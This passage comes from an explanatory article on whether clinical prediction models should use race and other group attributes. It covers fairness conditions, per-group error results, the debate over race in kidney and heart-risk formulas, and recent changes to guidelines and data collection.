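- Rationality: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀). The group does at least as well as it would with the blind model.
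- Envy-freeness: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′). The group would not get better predictions by claiming to be a different group.

If both conditions hold, people have no reason to withhold or misreport their group. A developer can check the conditions by training one additional model. They concern each group's average, so individuals can still be worse off. A model that meets them can also widen the gap between groups.

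A model can break these conditions because it adds the effects of attributes whose true effects are not additive. In one of the paper's examples, 25 young men and 25 old women have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 old men do not. A blind model predicts no disease for anyone and makes 50 errors. An aware linear model has a baseline score b for old men, adds s for women and a for the young, and predicts disease when the total is positive. To be right about young men, old women and old men, it needs b + a > 0, b + s > 0 and b < 0. Adding the first two gives b + a + s > −b > 0, so the model must predict disease for young women. It makes 24 errors, all on young women, for whom the blind model made none.

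On four of six clinical datasets, a standard logistic regression that used group attributes significantly violated a condition on error for at least one group. Another test used data from 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury, about half of whom died in intensive care. The model used 78 health features, and the aware version also used sex and race.

| Group | Error, blind | Error, aware |
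|---|---|---|
| White men | 30.0% | 21.9% |
| White women | 23.9% | 21.9% |
| Black men | 26.7% | 29.4% |
| Black women | 59.0% | 55.5% |
| Other men | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Other women | 27.0% | 20.4% |

Overall error fell by 1.4 points, but it rose for Black men and for men of other races. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that both increases are statistically significant, though at a lenient 10% threshold. The test set had only about 410 patients, so an increase of 2.7 points in a group of average size is about two people.

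For Black women, both models did worse than random guessing, and a separate model cut error by more than 30 points. In another dataset, separate models increased error by about 10 points for HIV-positive patients over 30. The smallest dataset had 181 patients and 26 features. Splitting its training patients into four groups leaves about 36 per group, the closest any of these studies comes to having more features than examples.

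Whether a group seems to gain from the use of race can depend on the error measure. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) found that adding race left overall accuracy at 76.75% and slightly raised accuracy for Black patients, from 78.6% to 78.8%. But the model then identified 43% of the Black patients whom the hospital admitted, down from 54%. Accuracy also rose for Hispanic patients, while the share of admitted patients identified fell from 49% to 39%. A hospital that relied on the model to prepare beds would therefore miss more admissions from both groups.

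Staff also decide whom to admit. If they admit Black patients less readily than equally ill White patients, an aware model learns to give the Black patients lower scores. Coots and colleagues warn that using race can make errors worse when groups differ in how often doctors diagnose a disease rather than in how often people have it.

### The case against race in clinical formulas

The best-known objection to using race comes from kidney medicine. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), the standard formula raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that greater muscle mass explained their higher creatinine. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same cut-off, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for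 a transplant. By contrast, including race in the cancer models usually leads to more screening for Black patients, because it raises their predicted risk.

Race is also a crude social category. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to ask or guess whether a patient is "Black, White, or other" before a heart-risk calculator would give a result. Broad categories can hide large differences. For example, Kerlikowske and colleagues could not separate Pacific Islander women, who are at higher risk of advanced breast cancer, from other groups.

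Others worry that doctors and patients may take a race coefficient to mean that biology explains a difference that really comes from poverty, discrimination or poor access to care. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this a "smoke screen" that can excuse inaction on the causes. They would use race only where there is evidence of a gain, but would still collect it to check how a model performs in each group. Coots and colleagues add that patients may lose trust in medicine, and that this could outweigh a clinical gain worth a dollar or two per person.

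Defenders of race-aware models reply that leaving race out of a model does not remove unequal risks. Khor and colleagues agree that race stands in for the effects of racism. They describe its use as a short-term way to direct care to people who need it while the causes persist. They also cite evidence that a kidney formula without race underestimated kidney function more for Black patients than for White ones.

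The most attractive option is to replace race with the factors it stands in for. Khor and colleagues mention cases where other measurements replaced race without reducing accuracy for any group, but the diabetes study shows that adding several plausible substitutes can fail. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's set of heart-risk equations, omits race and offers an optional measure of deprivation based on ZIP code. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) argues that an area's average is a poor guide to an individual, and keeps race in its model. In its data, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event. Deleting the race coefficient would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about 3 percentage points, so the model's other features account for most of the 15-point difference.

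### Changes in guidelines and data collection

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have dropped race-based tools. McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, notes that US health systems have adopted the 2021 race-free kidney equation unevenly.

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) recommends that doctors use PREVENT when deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. PREVENT replaces the older equations that included race, which Coots and colleagues used for heart disease. According to epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026), doctors should now consider treatment from a ten-year risk of 3%, roughly equivalent to 7.5% on the old scale. For patients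 with a risk between 3% and 5%, doctors should also consider "higher-risk ancestry", among other factors. Some information about ancestry has therefore moved from the equation to the doctor's judgement, where its effect on each group is harder to audit.

Omitting race can also change how regulators judge hospitals and clinics. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people and many dialysis patients, compares deaths among each dialysis centre's patients with the number a risk model predicts. It stopped collecting race and ethnicity data in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026) reports that removing race and ethnicity from the calculation could make thousands of centres look better or worse with no change in their care.
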